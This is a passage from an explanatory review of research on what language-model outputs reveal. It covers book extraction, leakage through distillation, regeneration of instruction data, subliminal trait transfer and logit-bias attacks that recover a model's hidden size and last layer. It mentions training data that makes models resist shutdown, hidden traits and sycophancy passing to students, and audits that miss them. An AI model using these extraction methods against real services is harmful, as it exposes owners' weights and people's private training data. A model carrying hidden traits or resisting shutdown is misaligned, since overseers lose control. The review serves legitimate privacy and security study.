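| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
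| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking, because they used different settings for each model and mostly report the single run that recovered the most. The low figure for GPT-4.1 doesn't show that it memorised little, because it stopped complying at the end of the first chapter and a more intensive version of the experiment recovered more. Even 4.0% of this book is about 3,200 words.

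This book was unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books: this one, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. None of the four models got past the opening of the novel *The Duchess War*. The researchers chose most of the books because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised them, and an earlier study had extracted a whole book from its weights. A randomly chosen book would probably give lower figures.

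The control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models, and none of them could continue it. One book is too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but guessing is not a plausible explanation for near-verbatim blocks of thousands of words.

The experiment shows that a model's answers alone can contain long stretches of its training text, but it is much weaker evidence about private records. A bestseller is quoted and copied all over the web, while a patient's note may appear in the training data only once, and repetition makes text much easier to detect, as Banaei and colleagues found for scientific papers. However, an attacker may have more reason to pay for extracting private records. Spending $120 on a damaged copy of a novel makes little sense when shops sell the book for much less, but they don't sell strangers' medical records.

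*Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to the case of a private record. It reports recovering memorised credentials, such as the keys programs use to log in to online services, from three deployed systems that return only text. A random key is also better evidence of memorisation than a sentence of prose, because general knowledge of language doesn't help a model guess it.

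### Students that trained on the source's records

Most research on whether students reproduce their source's training text uses students that saw the text themselves. In the largest such study, *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-weight source from Pythia, a family of open research models, on one million passages of web text. They then trained two 1.4-billion-weight models on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and the other, the student, to match the source's token probabilities at a temperature of 2. A passage counted as memorised if a model, given the passage's first 50 tokens, continued with exactly the next 50.

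The source had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the ordinarily trained model 0.17% and the student 0.07% (706 passages). The student had a slightly lower loss on new text than the ordinarily trained model, so it did not memorise less simply because it had learned less. The student reproduced 18 (0.9%) of the 1,955 passages that the source had memorised and the ordinarily trained model had not.

Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the different training objectives. Ordinary training pushes a model to give the actual next token a probability of 1, however uncertain the model is. Distillation pushes the student only towards the source's probabilities, and a small student that can't match a confident source can remain uncertain. They examined 696 passages that the source and an ordinarily trained small model had memorised but the student had not. Both small models were uncertain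 about these passages, but only the ordinarily trained one still gave the exact text a high probability.

The text the student did memorise was mostly repetitive, so file compression shrinks it a lot. A simple classifier using only compressibility and the source's loss flagged every passage that the student would go on to memorise, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged were correct. A quarter of the passages in that test were memorised. Among the full million, the same false-positive rate would produce about 2,000 false alarms alongside the 706 real cases, which is little enough text for an owner to discard easily. When the researchers removed the 706 passages and distilled again, the student memorised only four others.

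Repetitive text is also the easiest to guess, so some of the 706 may not be memorised. The reported rates cover only training passages, with no unseen passages for comparison. Cooper and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 0.04% for 50-token continuations, not far below the student's 0.07%, although they used a different model and different text. However, Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models trained on the same data memorised entirely different passages. This is evidence against guessing as the main explanation, because text that is easy to guess should have been easy for all three.

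The researchers also trained a student on text alone, which is all that many commercial services provide. They gave the source the first 50 tokens of each training passage and trained the student on what it wrote next. This student memorised the same share of passages, 0.07%, but it reproduced 50 of the passages that only the source had memorised, compared with 18 for the student trained on probabilities. This is probably because, whenever the source had memorised a passage, its reply began with the real continuation, so the student trained on a copy of the record. Withholding the probabilities would not have protected these records. But an ordinary user would rarely have the openings of an owner's private records to use as prompts.

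The main limitation is that the first student trained on the source's own training data, so the experiment compares two ways of training on the same records. The result is useful to a company that wants a smaller version of its own model and would otherwise train one on its customers' data. The experiment doesn't test the premise behind query access, that a student that never saw the records can't reveal them.

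The main experiment may also understate what students inherit. Of the passages the Pythia student memorised, 2.5% were ones only the source had memorised before. The share was 13% for an OLMo 2 student and 27% for a Qwen3 student trained on the same web text. The Qwen3 student memorised 0.26% of all passages, so its 27% amounts to roughly 700 passages in a million. The OLMo 2 and Qwen3 students still memorised far less than ordinarily trained models of the same size.

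Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, ran a smaller experiment with the same design and found that the benefit depends heavily on the method and the student's size. The source model, a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions and replies, reproduced 65.4% of a sample of the replies exactly.

| Training method | Replies reproduced by a student with 760 million weights | With 120 million weights |
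|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.3% | 33.0% |
| Source's token probabilities | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Source's text | 31.5% | 12.9% |
| MiniLLM | 9.0% | 6.0% |

Matching the source's probabilities helped the larger student very little. MiniLLM helped both students, probably because its loss swaps the source and student in the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The usual loss heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to text that is likely under the source, which pushes the student to cover everything. The reversed loss penalises it for writing text that is unlikely under the source, and the student can avoid that penalty while ignoring much of what the source can produce. The percentages are far higher than those of Borkar and colleagues because Singh used a much smaller data set and a different test. Singh also gives no exact-match rate for unseen instructions, which matters because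 a model may well guess a short reply.

### Students that never saw the records

*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* studies students that never see their source's training data, which is the separation query access is meant to provide. The researchers split 11,000 instructions with replies into two halves and checked for duplicates between them. They fine-tuned the source on one half and distilled the students using only the other. They repeated this with sources from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 families and six distillation methods, then ran seven membership attacks on the students to look for the records used to fine-tune the source.

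The AUC of attacks on the students ranged from 0.64 for generalised knowledge distillation to 0.83 for ImitKD, which trains the student on its own text. The best attacks on the source models scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Distillation therefore removed some of the evidence of membership, but no method removed all of it, even though the students had never seen the records.

The AUC overstates the risk to individuals. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the seven attacks found an average of 7.4% of members from the largest GPT-2 student, compared with 5% for guessing. If one in ten tested records were a member, only about 14% of the records flagged at that rate would be members. The strongest attacks did better, but they needed a suitable comparison model.

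Students trained only on the source's text were the easiest to attack at low false-positive rates. For the OPT models, attacks on these students found 32% more members than attacks on the others at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 67% more at 1%. The researchers suggest that the source sometimes reproduces sentences from its private data, and the student then trains on them. Borkar and colleagues' result for text-only students fits that explanation. Both studies suggest that text-only access can pass on more of the source's records than other kinds of access, even though it reveals the least about the source's probabilities.

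The paper also measures how much of the source's text a student can reproduce, but that result is harder to interpret. According to its introduction, students memorise 11.35% of the samples the source memorises. In the detailed results, however, 11.35% is the share of samples for which the source and the student reproduced the same number of tokens out of 32. A sample would count even if each model got only three tokens right, so the share of the source's records that someone could extract from a student could be much lower. Even a full match of 32 tokens would fall short of the usual 50.

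Membership and memorisation risks were also highest for different types of record. Membership attacks worked best on creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, with an AUC close to 0.90, and worst on classification, summaries and questions about a supplied text, with an AUC below 0.60. Reproduction, however, was highest for classification and questions about a supplied text. The researchers conclude that the two risks are distinct and that testing for one can miss the other.

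Predictability could explain much of this disagreement. A classification reply is often one of a few labels, and the answer to a question about a supplied text is usually in that text, so a student can produce the right words without having learned anything about the record. These records are also poor targets for membership inference, since a model that never trained on them would do just as well. A poem could be worded in countless ways, so an unusually high probability for one wording is much stronger evidence that the model trained on it. Comparing training records with similar unseen ones would distinguish predictability from memorisation. If predictability is the explanation, unseen classification questions would score as high as the training ones.

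### Recovering a model's instruction data

A student could also receive the source's training data if the source writes it out unprompted. After a language model has learned from web text, its developer trains it further on selected instructions, conversations and problems. Much of this data is expensive to produce, and companies often keep it secret. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, showed that some open models can be made to regenerate such data.

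Chat models learn special markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. Developers typically introduce these markers only in the later training that teaches a model to chat. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 13B only the opening markers of a conversation and let it continue. It wrote both a question and an answer. The researchers repeated this a million times and searched the model's published instruction data for the closest match to each sample.

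The amount of memorised text found depends heavily on what counts as a match. In one example, the model wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question, correct answer and explanation as a training example, but different wrong options. Character matching scored the pair at 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9 for approximate memorisation. The researchers instead used an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, and it scored the pair at 0.99. They estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of what an attacker can recover.

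A match in meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than a match in wording. Arithmetic problems of the same type resemble each other, so a model that had learned the type could write a problem close to a training example it never memorised. Barbero and colleagues set their threshold by inspecting examples and did not score unseen instructions as a control, so some of the matches they count may be imitation. Other matches leave little doubt. A different model, trained by reinforcement learning, reproduced one of its polynomial-division training questions word for word, even though such training rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach the model to repeat the questions.

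The difference between memorising and imitating hardly matters to someone who wants to copy the model's abilities. The researchers trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of the regenerated examples and compared it with a version trained on the original data. The model trained on regenerated examples solved 78% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 74% for the other version, and scored about the same on general knowledge. It did worse on harder mathematics (17% against 21%) and much worse on following precise instructions (50% against 66%).

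Barbero and colleagues conclude that distillation partly amounts to training on the source's original data. If so, a user who collects a source's answers may unknowingly collect pieces of its training set. The source's owner has the most obvious interest at stake, because the data in these experiments was public and consisted largely of exercises. But some companies train on conversations with their users, and the same tendency would then expose what those users wrote.

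The experiment doesn't show that this works through a commercial service. With an open model, the user controls the exact input, including the markers. A commercial service adds the markers itself, so an attacker would have to find a way to imitate them. The researchers leave open how serious the threat is for closed models.

### Why the studies disagree

The four studies of students differ in whether the student had seen the source's records and in what the researchers counted as a leak, so they answer different questions.

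| Study | Student trained on the source's records | What counts as a leak | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | no | identifying a member | less risk on average, almost no protection for some records |
| *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* | no | identifying a member; tokens reproduced | AUC of 0.64 to 0.83; reproduction unclear |
| Borkar and colleagues | yes | exact 50-token continuation | 0.07%, compared with 0.17% for ordinary training |
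| Singh | yes | exact reply | 6% to 47%, compared with 33% to 52% for ordinary training |

The two studies that found a clear benefit compared distillation with ordinary training on the same records, which is an easy baseline to beat. The two that kept the records away from the student used a stricter baseline, a student that reveals nothing, and every method fell short of it. Reproducing a record exactly is also much harder for an attacker than detecting that it was in the training data. A student can give a record a slightly higher probability than it otherwise would, which is enough for a membership attack, without coming close to writing it out.

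The type of task also matters. Borkar and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study by Verna Dankers and Vikas Raunak, which found that machine-translation students typically inherit what their source memorised. Those students learned from the source's text, and in the Pythia experiment that kind of training passed on more of the source's own memorised passages.

Studies disagree most sharply over temperature. Jagielski and colleagues found that a higher temperature during distillation made the source's training records easier to identify from the student, while Borkar and colleagues found that it made the student memorise less. Both can be right, because a higher temperature flattens the probabilities, and the effect of this depends on how the records reach the student.

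If the student isn't trained on the records, the clues to them are small differences in the source's other answers, as with the red images and the parrot. A higher temperature makes the student copy more of those differences. If the student is trained on the records, the greater risk is that it learns to write them out. To do that, it has to rank the right token first 50 times in a row, and the flatter targets from a higher temperature push it less towards that much certainty about any one token.

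This explanation fits both results, but neither study tests it. Jagielski and colleagues measured membership mostly in classifiers with separate data for the student, while Borkar and colleagues measured exact reproduction in language models with shared data. A test would have to vary the temperature for the same language models, with both shared and separate data, and measure membership and exact reproduction each time.

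A model's owner can't rely on temperature for protection. Someone distilling from the full probabilities sets the temperature themselves, and if they have only the model's text, there are no probabilities to rescale.

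## Information in answers that look unrelated

An owner who worries that a model will recite its training text can search the answers for that text before releasing them, but the search won't find information that no single answer contains. The ten photographs in the parrot example revealed one such fact, whether the source had trained on the parrot. Answers can also carry the labels of records the student never saw and, in language models, habits that the text never mentions.

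### Labels the source could only memorise

*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) uses randomly labelled data, because correct guesses can otherwise look like memorisation. Nothing about a record predicts its label, so a source that gets every label right must have memorised them.

Their smallest example uses points on a flat surface, each with one of three random labels. Once a small source network had memorised every label, the researchers trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. Students trained on the plain labels got about 30% of the held-out points right, no better than guessing. Students trained on the source's soft labels for the same points got about 50%, although they had never seen the source's answers for the held-out points. This is probably because a network has to bend the boundary between classes to fit a memorised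 point, which also changes its probabilities for nearby points.

A second experiment used addition that wraps around at 113, like hours on a clock, so 70 + 60 gives 17. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the source trained on 3,830 of them. Networks tend to memorise their training sums first and find the rule only much later. The researchers stopped one source while it was still mostly memorising, then trained students on its soft labels for some of its 3,830 sums. With enough of these sums, the students got all of the source's other training sums right but did about as badly as the source on new ones. Someone with such a student could largely work out which sums the source had trained on by checking which ones the student gets right.

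### Why enough soft labels reveal the whole function

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows how this happens. With two classes, the model multiplies each feature of a record by a weight and adds the results to get a logit, whose sign decides the class. Suppose records have two features, and the source returns a logit of 1 for the record (1, 1) and 3 for the record (1, −1). Then

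w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 3, so w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1

The student now has the source's exact weights, so it can compute that the source gives the record (1, 3) a logit of 2 − 3 = −1, which puts the record in the negative class. If the source memorised that record, the student has recovered its label without querying it. From a hard label for (1, 1), the student would have learned only that w₁ + w₂ is positive, which leaves infinitely many possible weights.

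A student generally needs about as many logits as there are features. Behrens and Zdeborová tested this with 1,600 features, where the source could memorise up to about 3,100 random labels. When the source had memorised about 2,016 labels and the student received logits for 80% of those records (about 1,613), the student got at least 99% of the remaining 403 right. With somewhat fewer logits, it still did better than guessing. Extra classes make the student's task easier because each answer supplies one logit per class. The number of answers needed stays about the same, while the source can memorise more records.

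Nobody can solve for a neural network's weights this simply, but the researchers saw a similar pattern in small networks. Students with too few soft labels did somewhat better than guessing on the held-out records. Past a certain number of labels, accuracy jumped to 100%, because the students matched the source's answers to all inputs instead of storing each soft label separately. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort 6,000 random number sequences into 1,000 random classes. Students with soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

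A low temperature removes most of this detail. At 0.1, the logits of 2, 1 and 0 from the dog, cat and fox example give the top class a probability of 0.99995, so the soft label works like a hard one. In the addition experiment, students at a temperature of 10 copied the source, including its failure to find the rule. The results of students at 0.1 no longer depended on the source, and some found the rule when given enough sums.

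Setting the smallest probabilities in each soft label to zero also lowered the students' accuracy on held-out records, so an owner who returns only the top few classes probably leaks less information in this way. Removing all records of one class from the student's training data was less effective, because the student could still do better than guessing on that class as long as the soft labels for other records kept their probabilities for it.

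Leakage is easier in these experiments than in hospital B's case, because the students' inputs were the source's own training records, while B sends scans of other people. The attacker also needs the held-out record, since only its label leaks. The leaked label could still matter to a patient if someone had their scan and wanted the diagnosis.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which has four steps:

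1. Tell the source model, in a standing instruction called a system prompt, that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

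The student names cats more often than it did before training. The filter can't prevent this, because the training data contains no mention of cats to remove. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the training data was computer code or written reasoning, and for harmful behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

The explanation depends on the source and student beginning with the same weights. Suppose fine-tuning then changes the source's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, the source's output changes by about J·Δ, where J lists how strongly the output depends on each weight. If the student trains to match that output, its weights move in the direction (J·Δ)J. The overlap between this move and Δ is (J·Δ)², which can't be negative. A small training step on any input therefore moves the student partly in the source's direction or at right angles to it.

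For example, suppose a model has two weights, and fine-tuning raises the source's weights by 3 and 1 while the student keeps the original values. On one input, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second, so the source's output is 5 higher than the student's. One training step on that input, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises the student's weights by 0.5 and 1. On a second input, the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and doesn't depend on the second, so the source's output was 3 higher than the student's before the step. The step raises the student's output on this second input by 0.5, although the student wasn't trained on it.

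*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes an experiment with a network that reads handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that mean nothing. A student that started from the same random weights as the network learned to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise, and could then read digits. With one kind of noise, it got 82.5% of them right. Students that started from different random weights did no better than chance.

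The argument doesn't show how much passes between models, and it doesn't apply when they start from different weights. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the ability to count letters did not pass from a Qwen source to a Nemotron student. The student counted correctly 9.8% of the time before training on the source's replies and 9.5% after, but reached 80.9% when trained on counting directly.

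Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. They found that telling a model it loves cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and that training a student on the numbers the model then writes installs a similar vector in the student. When they removed the vector from the source model while it wrote the numbers, the transfer almost disappeared. The account also explains why transfer fails between different models, since the same vector affects them differently.

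### The disputes of 2026

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training small matrices to add to them. The rank of these matrices limits how complicated the change can be. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

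Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, points out that earlier experiments used the same learning rate for every LoRA rank, although low ranks need a higher one. With a suitable rate for each and enough data, the trait transferred at every rank and when training all the weights. The low ranks needed only 10,000 examples, while training all the weights needed far more, and Feng used up to a million. Repeating the same 10,000 examples 40 times worked less well than using 25,800 different ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found the effect when training all the weights of a small model. LoRA makes the effect easier to produce but isn't required for it.

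Another of Nief and colleagues' findings still holds. A student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of replies with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The original model named them in 8.9%.

Tang and colleagues also challenged the claim that the source and student must share a starting point. They used base models, which have learned from web text but not from conversations, and varied what the two models had in common. In each run, they compared the probability that the student gave to the source's favourite animal with the probability given by control students, which trained on numbers from a source without the preference.

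| Source and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

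The effect is real in every row, but much larger between copies of the same model. Some of the strongest results between different models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. When students instead learned from the source's token probabilities, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Part of the reason may be that the source's preferences change how often it writes each number, and models with similar training share some associations. Tang and colleagues replaced the source's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments on chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so their order probably matters more in some models than in others.

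Madl found another kind of transfer that doesn't need a shared starting point. He made a small Pythia model favour a single word, such as "seven", and trained a student on its token probabilities with that word left out. The student's probability for "seven" still rose from below 0.01% to about 50%. The Pythia model also favoured related words such as "eight" and "nine", and language models store related words in similar ways, so training the student to favour those words made "seven" more likely too. Leaving out the 100 most closely related tokens as well reduced the probability to 3%. He got a similar result with company names, so a student may still learn about a name that has been deleted from the answers it trains on.

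A student can gain a different preference from the one its source had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one preference changed the student's others. A source that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases, the likelihood of some other preference rose by a larger factor than that of the source's own. All of the students started from the same model as the source.

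### What this implies for personal data

None of these studies tested whether a student picks up a fact about a person. A preference for cats is a poor substitute for such a fact, because the student already knows about cats and needs only a small change to prefer them. Choosing one of 30 colours takes about 5 bits of information, while a random ten-digit phone number takes 33. The drift from emerald to green also suggests that fine detail gets lost, and a phone number is useless unless every digit is right.

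The closest evidence comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who created a small network with random weights that turns four numbers into four others, so no model could already know its results. They fine-tuned the source on 50,000 examples of those results. The source then wrote 250,000 word lists and 10,000 replies to ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed any list or reply that contained digits or words from the task. A student from the same original model trained on the source's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. The student's predictions of the random network's results explained 38% of their variation, compared with 92% for the source and 27% for the best linear formula.

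Arbitrary information can therefore pass through unrelated text, at least in part, but here the student needed token probabilities. When a student trained on the text alone, its answers explained none of the variation, although it did learn to answer with four numbers. Text alone was enough in some other cases. Training on it raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, though the student already had this skill in weaker form. Text alone also passed on a hidden rule to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, but this took 50 times as many examples as training with probabilities, and the student followed the rule at most 17% of the time.

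All of these are general rules that the source learned from hundreds or thousands of examples, while a patient's note may appear in the training data only once. A student seems unlikely to recover such a note from answers about other subjects. Whether the note was in the training data is only one bit of information, and Jagielski and colleagues showed that this bit can pass to a student.

### Whether reading the answers would catch it

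*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can predict what a model will learn from ordinary-looking text. The team searched for sets of about 150 instructions and replies that would change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, for instance by making it act distressed. They then showed 64 of these sets to 21 machine-learning researchers, who had to choose among eight possible behaviours for each set. In 63% of trials, the researchers chose a behaviour that the set did cause. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, a high rate because many sets caused several of the behaviours.

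A leading language model got 86%. Much of its advantage came from naming resistance to being shut down, a behaviour that two-thirds of the sets caused. When only the behaviour each set was designed to produce counted as correct, the model was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Ye and colleagues had selected these sets partly because they were hard to judge, so ordinary answers may be easier. But the readers also had a list of eight possibilities, and no such list exists for everything a set of answers might reveal.

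According to *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), even the model that wrote the replies can't accurately classify them by the hidden intention behind them, but a method based on how likely the text is can. The paper does not yet show that the method works without a list of candidate intentions. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also notes that existing ways of preventing the transfer require knowing the trait in advance.

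Other checks look at how training on the answers changes a model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the weight changes the answers would cause are related to the source's steering vector, which could become a way to audit the answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for a prompt that would reproduce a trained student's behaviour, and often finds one that names the trait. Madl could predict the transfer in the digit-reading network before training any student by checking whether the first training step would move the student towards the source. No such check proved reliable in language models. A tendency to agree with users' false statements passed from source to student at about 63% of its original strength, and four kinds of audit missed it.

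Unlike these researchers, an owner worried about training records knows exactly what to look for. The most direct test is to train a student on the answers before releasing them, then run membership attacks on the student, as Jagielski and colleagues did. The test has to measure the student's probabilities as well as its text. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start of training, but the word didn't appear in the student's replies for the first thousand steps.

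## Recovering a model's size and weights from its answers

An owner who trains a test student can find out what the answers reveal about the training records, but not what they reveal about the source's weights. With logistic regression, a few logits are enough to calculate the weights. Larger models are harder, and a person who queries one might obtain any of the following:

- A copy of its behaviour. A student can give similar answers with completely different weights.
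- A fact about its design, such as its number of layers.
- Some of its weights.
- All of its weights, up to changes that leave every output the same.

Queries can't reveal the original order of the neurons in a layer, because swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change any output. This hardly matters to an attacker, because every ordering works equally well.

A student that matches its source's predictions hasn't necessarily recovered any of its weights, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extraction meets Distillation*. Their reconstructions of two CIFAR-10 classifiers gave the source's label only 56% and 58% of the time. The reconstructions beat plain distillation on three measures, but part of the attack used the sources' internal values, which a caller wouldn't have.

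### Finding the hidden size

Before a language model computes its logits, its earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each hidden number. As in logistic regression, each logit is a weighted sum, here of the hidden numbers with the weights in that token's row:

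logits = W × hidden vector

The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits. In LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, 8,192 hidden numbers determine 32,000 logits, so the logits can't vary freely. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this constraint to attack commercial models.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two, and four prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0) and (4, 5). The attacker sees only the last four columns of this table.

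| Token | Weights in W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| E | −1, 2 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 6 |

For example, D's logit for prompt 1 is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. In every row, the logit for prompt 3 is twice the logit for prompt 2 minus the logit for prompt 1, and the logit for prompt 4 is twice the logit for prompt 1 plus the logit for prompt 2. Unrelated columns would almost never follow such rules in every row. However many prompts the attacker adds, only two columns will be independent. The number of independent columns is called the rank, and here it equals the hidden size.

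Real logits contain rounding errors, so the columns never lie exactly in a space with as many dimensions as the model's hidden layer. The attacker therefore computes singular values, which measure how far the columns extend in each independent direction, and estimates the hidden dimension by counting the values before a sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and were off by at most one on five of them. On GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because the model barely used the other 11 directions at the precision they ran it.

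### Why the last layer can't be recovered exactly

The attacker can also recover the last layer's weights from the logits, but in an altered form. In the example, the attacker can treat the first two columns of logits as the weights, which gives A the weights 1 and 2, B the weights 2 and 1, and so on. With those weights and the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 2) and (2, 1), the model would produce the same logits.

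In general, the attacker recovers W × G, where G is an unknown square matrix with as many rows as the hidden size. Carlini and colleagues prove that no attack on the logits of a standard transformer can recover W exactly. Someone could rotate all the vectors inside the model, adjust each layer to work with the rotated versions, and rotate W to compensate. The new model would have a different last layer but give identical answers to every prompt, so an attacker couldn't tell the two apart from their answers.

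The last layer is also a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, roughly 2% of the total. The earlier layers aren't linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to them.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

Commercial services didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let callers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to ban a word. An attacker could add a large bias to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that would otherwise have come first.

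Suppose an attacker adds 100 to the logit of "fox", and the service returns a log probability of about 0 for "fox" and −97 for the token that would otherwise have come first. The difference is 97, so without the bias the logit of "fox" is 3 lower than the other token's. Each query gives four logits this way, all relative to the same token, and the attacker repeats the process until they have enough logits.

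With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

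OpenAI confirmed all five sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage. After they allowed for G, each recovered layer was nearly identical to the real one.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, the paper proposes refusing requests that use both logit bias and log probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't stop it, because a caller can raise a token's bias until that token comes first, and the bias needed reveals its logit. A provider can also mislead attackers by adding small random directions to the last layer. In the paper's test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024.

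Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the hidden size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers could only make the measured size larger. They also guessed that the model had about 7 billion weights, like most known models with that hidden size. The measurement is good evidence that the hidden size was at most about 4,650, but both guesses rest on what developers usually do.

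### Identifying a model from its logits

The last layer also sets rules that the logits in every answer follow. In the five-token example, C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's, D's is twice A's minus B's, and E's is twice B's minus A's. A model with a different last layer would follow different rules. Someone who knows these rules can check whether a set of logits came from this model without seeing the prompt.

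Finlayson and colleagues showed that this test can distinguish versions of a small model saved at different points in its training. A customer could use it to detect unannounced changes. If the answers change but the rules don't, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the rules change too, it has probably retrained the last layer. The test could also expose a company that sells access to someone else's open model as its own, although slight fine-tuning would avoid detection.

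Anyone who has worked out these rules can invent logits that obey them. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a stricter test. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so all hidden vectors lie on a sphere. The last layer stretches this sphere into an ellipse with as many dimensions as the hidden size. One full set of log probabilities is enough to check whether an answer lies on a given model's ellipse.

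Recovering the ellipse would also tell an attacker more about the last layer, because it would reduce the unknown G to a rotation. The researchers did this for a model with a million weights and a hidden size of 64. For larger models, the cost of the queries grows slightly faster than the cube of the hidden size, and the computing time grows with its sixth power. They estimated that the queries alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights. They also estimated that fitting the ellipse for the 70-billion-weight model would take thousands of years. Current methods therefore can't recover the ellipse for large models, although finding a model's hidden size can cost a few dollars.

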